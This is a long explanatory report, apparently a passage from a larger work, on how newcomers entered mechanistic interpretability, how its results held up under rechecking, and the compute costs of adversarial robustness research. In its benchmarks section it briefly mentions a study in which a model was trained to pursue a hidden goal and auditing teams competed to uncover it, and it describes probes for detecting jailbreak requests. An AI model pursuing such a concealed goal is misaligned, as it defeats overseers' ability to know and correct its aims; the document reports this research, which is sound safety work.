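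At a hackathon, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates tested ROME, a published method for changing a single fact in a language model. They used it to make a model place the Louvre in Rome, then gave the model the text "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from". The model completed it with "Rome". The original test for unwanted side effects had missed this, so the team proposed a stricter one. About eight months after the hackathon, an expanded version, again with co-authors from Apart Research, appeared in the *Findings* series of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

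Bilal Chughtai was an independent researcher when he became first author of *A Toy Model of Universality*, a study of how small transformers combine mathematical operations. ICML published it in 2023. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had supervised the project.

Newcomers therefore reached a finding without a supervisor, but all three papers had experienced co-authors. The three papers are also success stories, and nobody seems to have tracked the other entrants for long. In a survey after the 2022 hackathon, 28 participants put their chance of working on interpretability at 60% on average, up from 52.5% beforehand. People who enjoyed the weekend were probably more likely to answer the survey.

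### Nanda's timetable for beginners

By 2025 Nanda led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had supervised about 50 people. That September he advised beginners to move through three stages:

- **Basics, for one month at most.** A full-time beginner spends up to about 200 hours on the main techniques and on writing a simple transformer.
- **Small projects, for two to four weeks.** Each takes one to five days, and the beginner expects to throw most of them away.
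- **Sprints of one or two weeks.** After each sprint the beginner drops the project unless it looks very promising, so only good ideas grow into long projects.

Nanda told beginners to practise running and interpreting experiments first, and to borrow a research question from a mentor or an existing paper. He ordered the skills by how quickly a person can learn from mistakes. A beginner finds out within minutes whether an experiment ran properly, but may need months to find out whether a question was worth asking. He also suggested producing a new graph every few minutes where possible, which only makes sense in a field where most experiments finish quickly.

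Nanda also said that people completely new to interpretability often published at a top conference within a few months under his mentoring. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he put the time at three or four months. That presumably means the time to write the paper, since conference review itself takes months.

He did this mentoring through MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced researchers. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (2025) describes how he chose participants. Applicants spent about 12 hours on a research problem they chose and sent him a write-up. He planned to admit about 32 to five weeks of paid online training, which ended with a two-week project in pairs. About eight would then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley writing papers, and he would give each pair an hour and a half a week. The whole course ran from late September to late March,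 and many people stayed on for another 3 to 12 months to finish.

Five of the eight people in one 2025 group had little or no earlier experience of interpretability. Nanda reports that everyone in his recent groups published at a top conference. Over three years, his 50 or so trainees produced more than 30 papers, 15 of them at top conferences. Because they worked in pairs, 15 papers could cover about 30 people, or fewer if some wrote more than one. These results are impressive for newcomers, but Nanda had watched most of the trainees do research before accepting them. The results show what talented beginners can do with close supervision and small experiments, but are much weaker evidence of what someone working alone could do.

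### Results from MATS and ARENA

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which covered every area of AI safety, and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of these respondents, 68% had published some alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum that doesn't require peer review. When asked about their publications, 78% said the work possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS.

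Papers often needed more time than the main programme allowed. The main MATS programme in early 2024 lasted ten weeks, and 36 people then continued for four months. MATS found that many participants were only just gaining momentum when the ten weeks ended. About 75% of those who continued eventually released a paper, a blog post or code. MATS also reports a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed papers, but describes it both as a share of this whole group and as a share of those who released something.

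Later counts show the same advantage for people who continued. The table groups people by the last phase they attended, using data from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026).

| MATS cohort | Published after the main programme only | Published after an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
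| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

The extension gave people more time, but MATS also chose who could continue, so the table can't separate the effect of extra time from that of selection. Earlier cohorts have also had longer to publish. In cohort 9, 12 of 87 people had a paper after only about six months. In another MATS survey, from 2025, only about a third of the 106 people analyzed reported a paper at a top conference. The share among all participants was probably lower, since more successful alumni were probably more likely to respond. Nanda's trainees did better, so their results are a poor guide to how quickly newcomers published in general.

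ARENA, a course of four to five weeks in London, teaches research engineering for AI safety and doesn't aim to produce papers. Participants spend one week on interpretability, replicating well-known results such as the indirect object circuit. During the spring 2025 course, the 28 participants' average rating of their own knowledge of interpretability rose from 3.4 to 6.1 out of ten. Eight participants finished with a confirmed offer of full-time work in AI safety, but most of those eight had the offer before the course began. Eleven of the 28 had doctorates or were studying for one, so many newcomers to interpretability already had research experience.

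Places on such programmes were scarce. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes mentors' time as the programme's main limit, and 95% of the mentors surveyed said another trainee would take time from their own projects. EleutherAI, a research group that works in the open, ran a less selective summer programme that covered interpretability and other subjects.

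| Programme | Applicants | Places offered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| ARENA, spring 2025 | about 350 | 33 | 9% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | 5% |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 571 | 30 or 35 | 5–6% |
| EleutherAI summer programme | over 500 | 142 | at most 28% |

The 2026 MATS figures come from MATS (2026), and both numbers for ARENA's summer 2026 offers come from ARENA. At EleutherAI, 99 people were still active at the end, and the 12 original projects led to at least four publications.

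Mentors found it hard to tell who would do well. For three cohorts, MATS compared applicants' scores on a general programming test with mentors' later ratings of their work. The scores predicted who got a place but were almost unrelated to the later ratings. Interpretability mentors valued mathematics and research skill highly, while mentors in AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, cared more about software engineering. A person could therefore have the hardware and programming skill that interpretability required and still fail to get a mentor.

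### How long a first robustness paper took

Robustness papers usually report how long a network took to train, but rarely how long the researchers had worked in the field. Without a group of newcomers with known start dates, the comparison has to rely on individual cases.

Access to hardware could determine when a person started work on a new ImageNet defence. Xie and Balaji relied on internships at Facebook, and the Buffalo team had to leave out a comparison. Carlini described a case in which six months of work on a defence produced nothing to publish, which is also much harder on a newcomer than a failed five-day project.

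Attacks were closer to interpretability in both cost and pace. Carlini and three co-authors spent two months on thirteen defences. Even if they all worked full-time, each defence took on average less than three weeks of one person's time, not much longer than one of Nanda's sprints. A beginner would have been slower than these experts. But one entry in the 2022 interpretability hackathon used adversarial examples to change how a program played an Atari game, so a newcomer could also get a first robustness result in a weekend.

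In 2020, Wong and colleagues cut robust training on CIFAR-10 from days to minutes, so defences on small images also became quick to test. From then on, a newcomer could get fast feedback in either field. Robustness research still took much longer than interpretability when it involved ImageNet defences, or when a researcher had to show that an unusual defence worked.

### What brought people into interpretability

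Low compute requirements made quick results possible, but most of the growth came after 2022, when the skill barrier had fallen a lot. By then, newcomers could use TransformerLens, Nanda's tutorials and his list of 200 open problems, which he had graded by difficulty. The compute barrier for this kind of work does not explain the timing, because it had hardly changed since 2019, when anyone with a laptop could have patched GPT-2 Small's activations.

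Growing public interest in language models probably contributed too, but the November 2022 hackathon took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the first wave did not depend on that release. The rise in MATS applications from 429 to about 2,200 is more likely to reflect general interest in AI, because the figures include subjects such as policy that need no GPUs.

ARENA comes closest to a fair comparison between subjects, because all its participants studied the same topics in the same office. In 2025, participants estimated that learning the interpretability material on their own would have taken 3.1 weeks, compared with 2.7 for reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and 1.3 for language-model evaluations. Interpretability was still the most popular of the three, with eight votes for favourite part of the course, compared with six for reinforcement learning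 and three for evaluations. Another eight people chose their final projects. With 28 voters the gaps are small, but they do not suggest that people liked interpretability because it was easy to learn. Nanda thought the subject itself attracted people, because neural networks are strange and important and nobody understands them. He also thought interpretability researchers were better at publicising their work than most people in AI safety.

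In winter 2023–24, 52% of the final presentations at MATS were about interpretability, even though the programme reimbursed computing costs, which should have made subjects that need more computing more attractive. This share partly reflects who the mentors were, because MATS chose them first and let them pick their trainees. Nanda alone took 10 of the 63 trainees.

Money allowed the programmes to grow. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1 million to ARENA. It is less clear that pay attracted people. Former MATS participants, who had received $40 an hour, told Rocket and colleagues that they would have accepted an average of $13.50, and 35% would have taken part unpaid. In winter 2023–24, 15 people joined Nanda's training without a stipend because the programme could not afford to pay them. People who could not manage on a low income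 may never have applied, and so would not be included in these surveys.

In the 2024 alumni survey, 72% called mentoring the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their fellow participants. In the 2025 survey, alumni most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21) as benefits. One participant in ARENA's 2026 course said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, since they could have taught themselves the material nearly as fast.

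In none of these cases did the cost of compute change while mentors, tools and public interest stayed the same, so nobody can calculate how much of the growth was due to compute costs. Robustness offers a partial check, because attacks on downloaded models also took little compute, and newcomers had a free course and a public leaderboard from 2020. That field produced thousands of papers, many more than a few hundred interpretability researchers could have written. Yet in the same 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda named adversarial robustness among the safety topics that got too little discussion. Low compute requirements were therefore not enough to make a subject popular among people who came for AI safety. They seem to have been more of a precondition, allowing Nanda to train 30 people at a time online and strangers to finish a project in a weekend.

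### Whether too many people joined

Nanda helped bring people into interpretability, and later argued that it attracted more than its share of them. He called it "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a problem that clever people find hard to leave alone. He thought its popularity was partly good, because it drew in people who would otherwise have done no safety work, possibly including him. But he also thought it was partly bad, because people chose the subject for its appeal and left other useful areas short of researchers. The summary of Wiblin's interview with him describes interpretability as "probably too popular" compared with other alignment research.

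MATS had made a similar decision earlier, planning after its winter 2023–24 programme to make interpretability less dominant in future cohorts. The programme had about 60 participants, and Rocket and colleagues estimated that there were around 500 technical AI safety researchers at the time, so MATS's choice of mentors could noticeably shift the balance of the field.

Some critics had a more basic reason for thinking that interpretability deserved less attention. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that the work pursues too many goals, and that success could help companies build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes a growing debate among experts over whether the research is worth doing. Nanda had given up hope of fully understanding a large model, but still saw "a high chance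 this is a medium big deal" and wanted more talented people to work on it. He thought interpretability made up too large a share of AI safety work, but that AI safety as a whole should be much larger.

Easy entry could also lead newcomers to crowd into the same topics. In his September 2025 advice, Nanda warned that people who had followed the field from a distance often chose subjects that experienced researchers were leaving, such as small improvements to sparse autoencoders. He included some of his own papers in that criticism.

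The best argument for the inflow into interpretability is that the training was useful elsewhere. Nanda suggested that people struggling to enter any area of AI safety might benefit from learning some interpretability first, because it was easy to start without much compute and taught general technical skills. One of his trainees, Cody Rushing, moved to AI control at Redwood Research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that interpretability researchers' skills and tools transferred well to neglected problems outside traditional interpretability. Nanda also counted seven former trainees doing interpretability at leading AI companies and two running research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

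How much interpretability's popularity reduced work in neglected areas depends on what its researchers would have done otherwise. When Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 participants, 24% said they would probably have done alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one, while 21% would have worked at a technology company on something else. The survey covered all subjects, so it can't show how many interpretability researchers would have chosen a neglected area. Nanda doubted that people could switch freely. He thought he would be much less effective in another field because he is motivated by quick feedback, but he advised anyone without a strong preference to choose a less crowded subject. More applicants would not necessarily have meant more interpretability researchers, since teams and mentors could take on only a limited number of people at a time.

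## How well quick interpretability results held up, 2023 to 2025

A newcomer to interpretability could run an experiment in minutes but needed much longer to learn whether they had interpreted the result correctly. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers rechecked some of the field's best-known results and methods and found that several were weaker than they had looked. Most of these checks needed no more hardware than the original experiments, but somebody had to think of the right comparison.

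### How an explanation can look right and be wrong

An explanation can fit the examples a researcher happened to choose and fail on others. AI Frontiers describes a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. The pattern disappeared when they switched to a different set of texts. The same problem arose in 2023 with a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components it used for one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The hackathon team that found the "an" neuron had guarded against this error by checking the neuron on a large sample of varied text.

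A result can also look impressive because nobody has compared it with something simpler. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's output. According to AI Frontiers, a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they could hardly have been showing what the network had learned. Nanda gives a similar example from research on removing dangerous knowledge from models. The designers of one method, RMU, thought it worked by adding a meaningful direction to the model's activations. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because any sufficiently large addition broke the model.

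To test whether a few components explain a behaviour, a researcher ablates (disables) everything else and checks whether the behaviour survives. Several reasonable ablation methods exist, and their results can differ enough to change the answer.

### How the test changed a circuit's score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured how much these choices matter. Chughtai had been one of the newcomers who published in 2023. The team compared the tests in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested several published circuits, including the 26-head circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small for sentences about Mary and John.

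Wang and colleagues had scored their circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour. With *D* again standing for the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John":

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{D_{\text{circuit alone}}}{D_{\text{full model}}}\times 100\%$$

A score of 100% means that the circuit ranks "Mary" above "John" by the same margin as the full model does, and a negative score means that it ranks "John" higher. The original score was 87%. Miller and colleagues kept the same circuit and changed only the test.

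| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to disable | Whole attention heads | Single connections between heads | Much higher |
| What to put in its place | Average activation over similar sentences with other names | Activation from one such sentence | Lower |
| Where to disable it | Only at the word positions the circuit specifies | At every word position | Lower |
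| Sentences behind the average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| How to combine sentences | Average *D* first, then divide | Divide for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The last choice can change the result considerably, as a made-up example shows. Suppose *D* in the full model is 4 for one sentence and 1 for another, and the circuit gives 2 for both. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.5, or 80%, while dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

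Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% and others below zero. Disabling connections at specific word positions, the test that best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave a median score well over 100%, which suggests that the circuit leaves out something that normally weakens the model's preference for "Mary". Scores also varied a lot from sentence to sentence, so even when the average was good, the circuit did not behave like the model on many sentences.

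None of this refutes the account of how GPT-2 Small finds the name, but the 87% figure depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation even changes the task the circuit has to perform. Replacing a component's activation with zeros removes everything the component contributes, so to pass, a circuit must include the parts that work out that a name should come next. Replacing the activation with an average over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common, including the need for a name, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

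The same point changed how another well-known study was interpreted. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic circuit-finding programs on tiny transformers whose weights came from a compiler, so the algorithm inside was known exactly. One of the transformers calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". Its algorithm uses one connection only for information about positions, which is the same for every input.

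Conmy and colleagues counted that connection as part of the correct circuit because setting it to zero breaks the model. But the search programs swapped in activations from other inputs, which leaves the position information intact. The connection therefore didn't matter by the programs' test, and they scored lower for leaving it out. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match that test, and adapted two of the programs to rate connections instead of whole components, all three programs found the circuit perfectly. Conmy helped them reproduce the original work.

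### Sparse autoencoders against a simple classifier

By 2024, many interpretability researchers were working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* observes that few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard methods. Most studies measured how accurately the SAE reconstructed the model's activations, which doesn't show whether the SAE is useful.

In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team including Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda published disappointing results from using SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. Their baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The SAE version did the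 same with a few SAE features.

The team expected the SAE version to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They trained on 4,046 examples, some containing jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying), and tested on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

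The results went the other way:

- **The linear probe was almost perfect.** It scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one.
- **A single SAE feature was not enough.** Classifiers based on one feature could not even fit the training data.
- **About 20 features fitted the training data but transferred less well.** They also did well on new requests of the same kind, but clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones.
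- **The SAE had lost some of the relevant information.** A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the originals. On familiar requests the loss was only 0.0018.

Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team removed such clues before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe and made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simpler methods could find similar flaws in datasets. It also notes that earlier studies reporting success with SAEs had each examined a single example, with baselines of uneven quality. SAEs did beat the baselines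 on some datasets, but the paper found no consistent improvement from adding them to a set of ordinary methods.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledged that one failed task is weak evidence against a general tool. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. The overall pattern persuaded the DeepMind team, since other groups had found negative results on steering models and on making them forget things, and convincing successes were rare. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority, kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

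A linear probe takes far less compute than an SAE, so limited hardware doesn't explain why this comparison came so late. Inexperience doesn't explain it either, because experts led the work on SAEs. Newcomers who followed them had little reason to suspect that the missing baseline mattered.

### The skills that take longest to learn

Nanda's ordering of research skills by speed of feedback has four levels.

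| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment, and reading a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, and writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, deciding when to give up on a project, and recognising a bad idea before trying it |
| Months | Having good research ideas |

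Doubting one's own result doesn't fit neatly into one row, because a beginner can quickly learn to read a graph, but Nanda counts noticing that the graph doesn't support the claim among the slow skills. Unlike a bug, which often produces an error message, a false conclusion may come with a beautiful graph and no warning.

The skills that take longest to learn make up research taste, the intuition for which questions are promising and which results are suspicious. Nanda warns that beginners often become confident in their ideas long before they learn to lose confidence in bad ones. He also thinks exciting results deserve extra suspicion, because most true results are dull and many false ones are exciting. *My research process* advises researchers to assume that the most likely explanation is usually one they have not thought of, and to ask someone else for alternatives.

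A mentor can matter more than a better GPU. A mentor can supply a research question when the beginner can't yet judge one, point out a missing baseline, and press the beginner to drop a failing project. The beginner also gets faster practice by comparing judgements with a mentor every week, since someone working alone may take months to discover that an idea was bad. Nanda suggests writing down questions before a meeting, predicting the mentor's answers, and then asking about any that are surprising.

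Nanda, himself a mentor, wrote that at least one paper he had co-authored in the previous year or two was surely "substantially false", and warned readers not to trust a paper just because a well-known researcher's name was on it.

### Topics that went out of fashion

A correct result can still lose its value when the field moves on. Nanda warned newcomers about topics he considered fads, which had been popular for a year or so before running into limits. Newcomers often take up such topics late because the papers they learn from are already a year or two old.

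He counts toy models trained on mathematical tasks among these fads, despite his own success with modular addition. Researchers already know that such networks can sometimes be understood, and he doubts that more detailed findings will carry over to real language models. With circuits like the one for Mary and John, researchers could find the responsible heads, but it was often unclear what to do next, because a single head may do several unrelated things. By 2025, finding another circuit no longer counted as a new contribution.

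The topics that took the least compute and had the best tutorials were therefore often past their peak. Nanda didn't think this was a problem for a beginner's first practice projects, but it mattered later, when choosing a paper topic required the kind of judgement that takes longest to learn.

### How each field catches its errors

A robustness claim specifies a network, a perturbation budget and an accuracy. If an attacker finds images within the budget that the network misclassifies, anyone can run them through the network and see that the claimed accuracy was too high, regardless of how the attacker found them. This made Athalye and colleagues' conclusions about masked gradients hard to dispute.

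An explanation of a network rarely makes a claim definite enough for one counterexample to refute. If somebody finds a sentence on which the Mary and John circuit fails, its defenders can reply that the circuit explains most sentences of that type, or that the ablation caused the failure. Both replies may be reasonable, because every explanation simplifies. A counterexample therefore usually narrows an explanation, and researchers haven't agreed on how far an explanation can be narrowed before it counts as wrong. Interpretability also seems to have no equivalent of Athalye and colleagues' audit of a whole conference, so the share of its quick results that would survive a determined check is unknown.

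Attacks borrowed from robustness research can provide a sharper test. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced words with synonyms and checked whether an SAE's 20 most active features stayed the same. Replacing a single word left only about 11 of the 20 unchanged in GPT-2, averaged over the layers, and about 17 or 18 in Gemma 2 2B. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, fewer than five stayed the same in GPT-2.

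Even this is less decisive than an attack on a classifier, which leaves the correct label unchanged, because replacing a word with a synonym can change what a language model computes. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the single-word replacements, and in those cases different features may accurately describe a different calculation. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated a limit on how far an SAE could depart from the model for any input in a defined neighbourhood. Taking this limit into account during training reduced it by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Yet they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would always survive, which they attributed partly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

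### Benchmarks for explanations

RobustBench made robustness claims easier to compare by testing every model in the same way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to do something similar for interpretability methods with *MIB*. Their benchmark fixes the tasks, language models, altered inputs for patching, and scoring. It keeps one set of test questions private so that nobody can tune a method to them, and publishes the results on two leaderboards.

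The first leaderboard is for methods that find circuits. Instead of scoring one circuit, MIB asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It scores each one and measures how far the scores are from perfect:

$$f_k=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{distance}=\int_0^1 |1-f_k|\,dk$$

Here *m* is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, *N* is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything disabled, and *C*ₖ is the circuit with a share *k* of the connections. A distance of zero is best. Using many circuit sizes prevents a researcher from picking the one that happens to look good.

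MIB also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. The table's last column shows how well each method identified that circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method, on sentences like the one about Mary and John | Distance, GPT-2 Small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
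| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimating the same effects from gradients in five steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Patching each connection works very well on GPT-2 Small, the model many newcomers learned on, but badly elsewhere. This may be because the method is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Another possible reason is that it tests connections one at a time, and removing several together can have a different effect. A researcher who tried it only on GPT-2 Small would not have seen either problem.

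The second leaderboard tests whether a method can locate a particular concept. In one task, Gemma 2 2B answers multiple-choice questions, and the method must find where the model stores the position of the correct answer. MIB copies the value at the location the method chose from one question into another and counts how often the model's answer changes as predicted. Averaged over layers and test sets, the success rate was 77% for a method trained specifically to find this concept, 63% for selecting from the model's ordinary neurons, and 51% for selecting from SAE features. SAEs did no better than neurons on the benchmark as a whole, which supports the conclusion the DeepMind team reached on quite different tasks.

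Competition on MIB has already produced better methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports gains from combining several circuit-finding methods and from discarding components whose effects were unstable. A leaderboard also gives newcomers baselines they might not have thought to run.

But MIB doesn't settle the problem that Miller and colleagues found. Mueller and colleagues accept that the altered input and the scoring rule largely define the task, so fixing these choices makes results comparable but doesn't make the choices right. The benchmark also ranks methods and can't show that an individual explanation is correct. For example, every method failed to find where Gemma 2 2B stores the carried one during addition. Possible reasons include that the model doesn't carry the one at all, or that it stores the information in a form the methods can't detect.

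Researchers can get a clearer answer by planting something for others to find. Nanda's favourite example is a study in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other teams competed to discover it. Teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team without access to the model's internals came second. The test has a definite right answer, but with so few teams it provides little evidence of how much the interpretability tools helped. Standards were still unsettled in late 2026, when *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) endorsed calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

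### Whether the whole approach is mistaken

The May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers attributes these failures to the expectation that language models can be understood neuron by neuron, and notes that weather forecasters do not follow individual molecules. It argues that because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The essay reviews a decade of methods, from pictures of what excites a neuron to SAEs, and concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". It recommends putting fewer resources into mechanistic work and studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach its author has helped to develop.

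Nanda accepts much of the diagnosis. He gave up on completely understanding a large model because it has a long tail of minor rules and biases alongside some understandable structure. But he argues that researchers don't need a complete explanation to do something useful, such as diagnosing a strange failure or monitoring a model for misuse. He thinks they should choose a practical task, compare their method with the best simple alternative, and drop the method if it does worse.

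The DeepMind experiment partly supports both sides. The elaborate method did worse than a linear probe, which fits the AI Frontiers essay's argument. But the probe also reads the model's internal activations, so the result gives little reason to stop studying models' internals. A probe is also close to what the essay recommends, since it looks for a pattern across many neurons without trying to trace the mechanism. The two sides therefore agree more on methods than the essay's title suggests.

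They disagree more about how useful a partial understanding is when the unusual cases matter most. The probe's near-perfect score on unfamiliar requests is encouraging, but the test included only two new jailbreaks, and neither was designed to fool the probe.

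## Costs and skills in both fields, 2024 to 2026

By 2024, the largest interpretability projects used more compute than the largest runs in robustness research. A first project in either field still needed little compute, because newcomers could download more of what they needed, including large pretrained models and Google's pretrained sparse autoencoders.

### Record results on CIFAR-10

In 2020, Wong and colleagues trained a fairly robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes on one graphics card. Setting a record on the same small images took far more resources. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million generated images. Their best classifier kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8, three percentage points above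 the previous record.

Training the model took more than 10²¹ FLOP, at least seven times the estimate for Xie and colleagues' ImageNet run on 128 GPUs. On H100s at full speed, 10²¹ FLOP would take about 660 to 4,100 GPU-hours, depending on the number format. The team worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more images. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

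$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*L* is the loss on test images, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Both *B* and *E* depend on how realistic the artificial images are, and *A*, α and β are fitted constants.

With some of the most realistic images, a lab with ten times as much compute should make its network about 3.6 times larger and its dataset about 2.7 times larger. With the least realistic images, the factors are about 5.4 and 1.9, because adding more of those images helps less. Earlier record-holders had divided their compute inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best method with 20% less training compute, and with the same compute they beat it by a point using a network a third of the size. A small lab can use these findings without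 repeating the many training runs behind them.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, regardless of compute. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes made the original label wrong, as with a horse that no longer looked like one. Further progress on CIFAR-10 therefore depends mostly on better methods and on attack rules that exclude such images.

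### A rival that used a third of the compute

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scored 74.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.7% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model, and took about 35% as much compute to train. The method adds random noise to each image and then applies a filter many times before the network classifies it. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour, which removes faint patterns but keeps edges sharp.

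In their theory, the two steps stop different attacks. The filter pulls an altered image back towards a natural one, so it works best against attacks that need nearly the whole perturbation budget. The noise moves the image in a random direction, so it works best against attacks that succeed only within a very narrow range of changes.

Random noise makes an attacker's gradients unreliable, as in one of the ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Stalder and colleagues also ran a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over many random draws, and it removed part of the improvement.

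| Network | Without noise and filter | With both, standard AutoAttack | With both, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 3,000 epochs | 71.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

The first number in each network's name is its depth and the second is its width. The 71.4% in the last row comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained that network on a larger set of artificial images.

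Under the stronger attack, the new model scores 73.0%, slightly below the 73.7% of the earlier record-holder, which does not rely on random noise. The new method therefore nearly matched the record with much less compute. RobustBench's original rules would have excluded the new model because it behaves randomly. Stalder and colleagues rank it second among RobustBench's entries on AutoAttack and claim a record only among models without extra processing after training.

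They acknowledge that the filter probably masks gradients too. When they attacked their smaller networks with a method that avoids this, much of the extra benefit at larger budgets disappeared, but robust accuracy at the standard budget was still at least 5.5 points higher than without the noise and filter. They could not afford to repeat the long training runs, so it is unclear how much the scores vary between runs.

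### Making a pretrained model robust

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, matches images to text descriptions. It can sort photographs into categories it wasn't specifically trained on by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP to process the image, so making CLIP more robust can make those systems more robust too.

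In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) adapted CLIP with adversarial training on ImageNet. Earlier methods attacked the match between an image and its label, or pushed CLIP's internal description of the image away from the original. The new method also attacked the match between the image and a caption of about 50 words, to help CLIP retain details such as colour and setting under attack.

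Training took about ten hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. The team used ten attack steps and a perturbation budget of 4, but needed only two passes through ImageNet because CLIP had already learned to recognise images. The program processed each image about 22 times, compared with about 900 times in the longest runs by Singh and colleagues. The whole run used, at a rough estimate, 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute used for the CIFAR-10 record.

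The ten hours don't include generating the captions, which took two A100s about ten days, or 480 GPU-hours, with an eight-billion-parameter model. A smaller model generated captions in about 72 GPU-hours, and CLIP's results with these captions were about as good. Training a larger version of CLIP took four A100s six days, or 576 GPU-hours.

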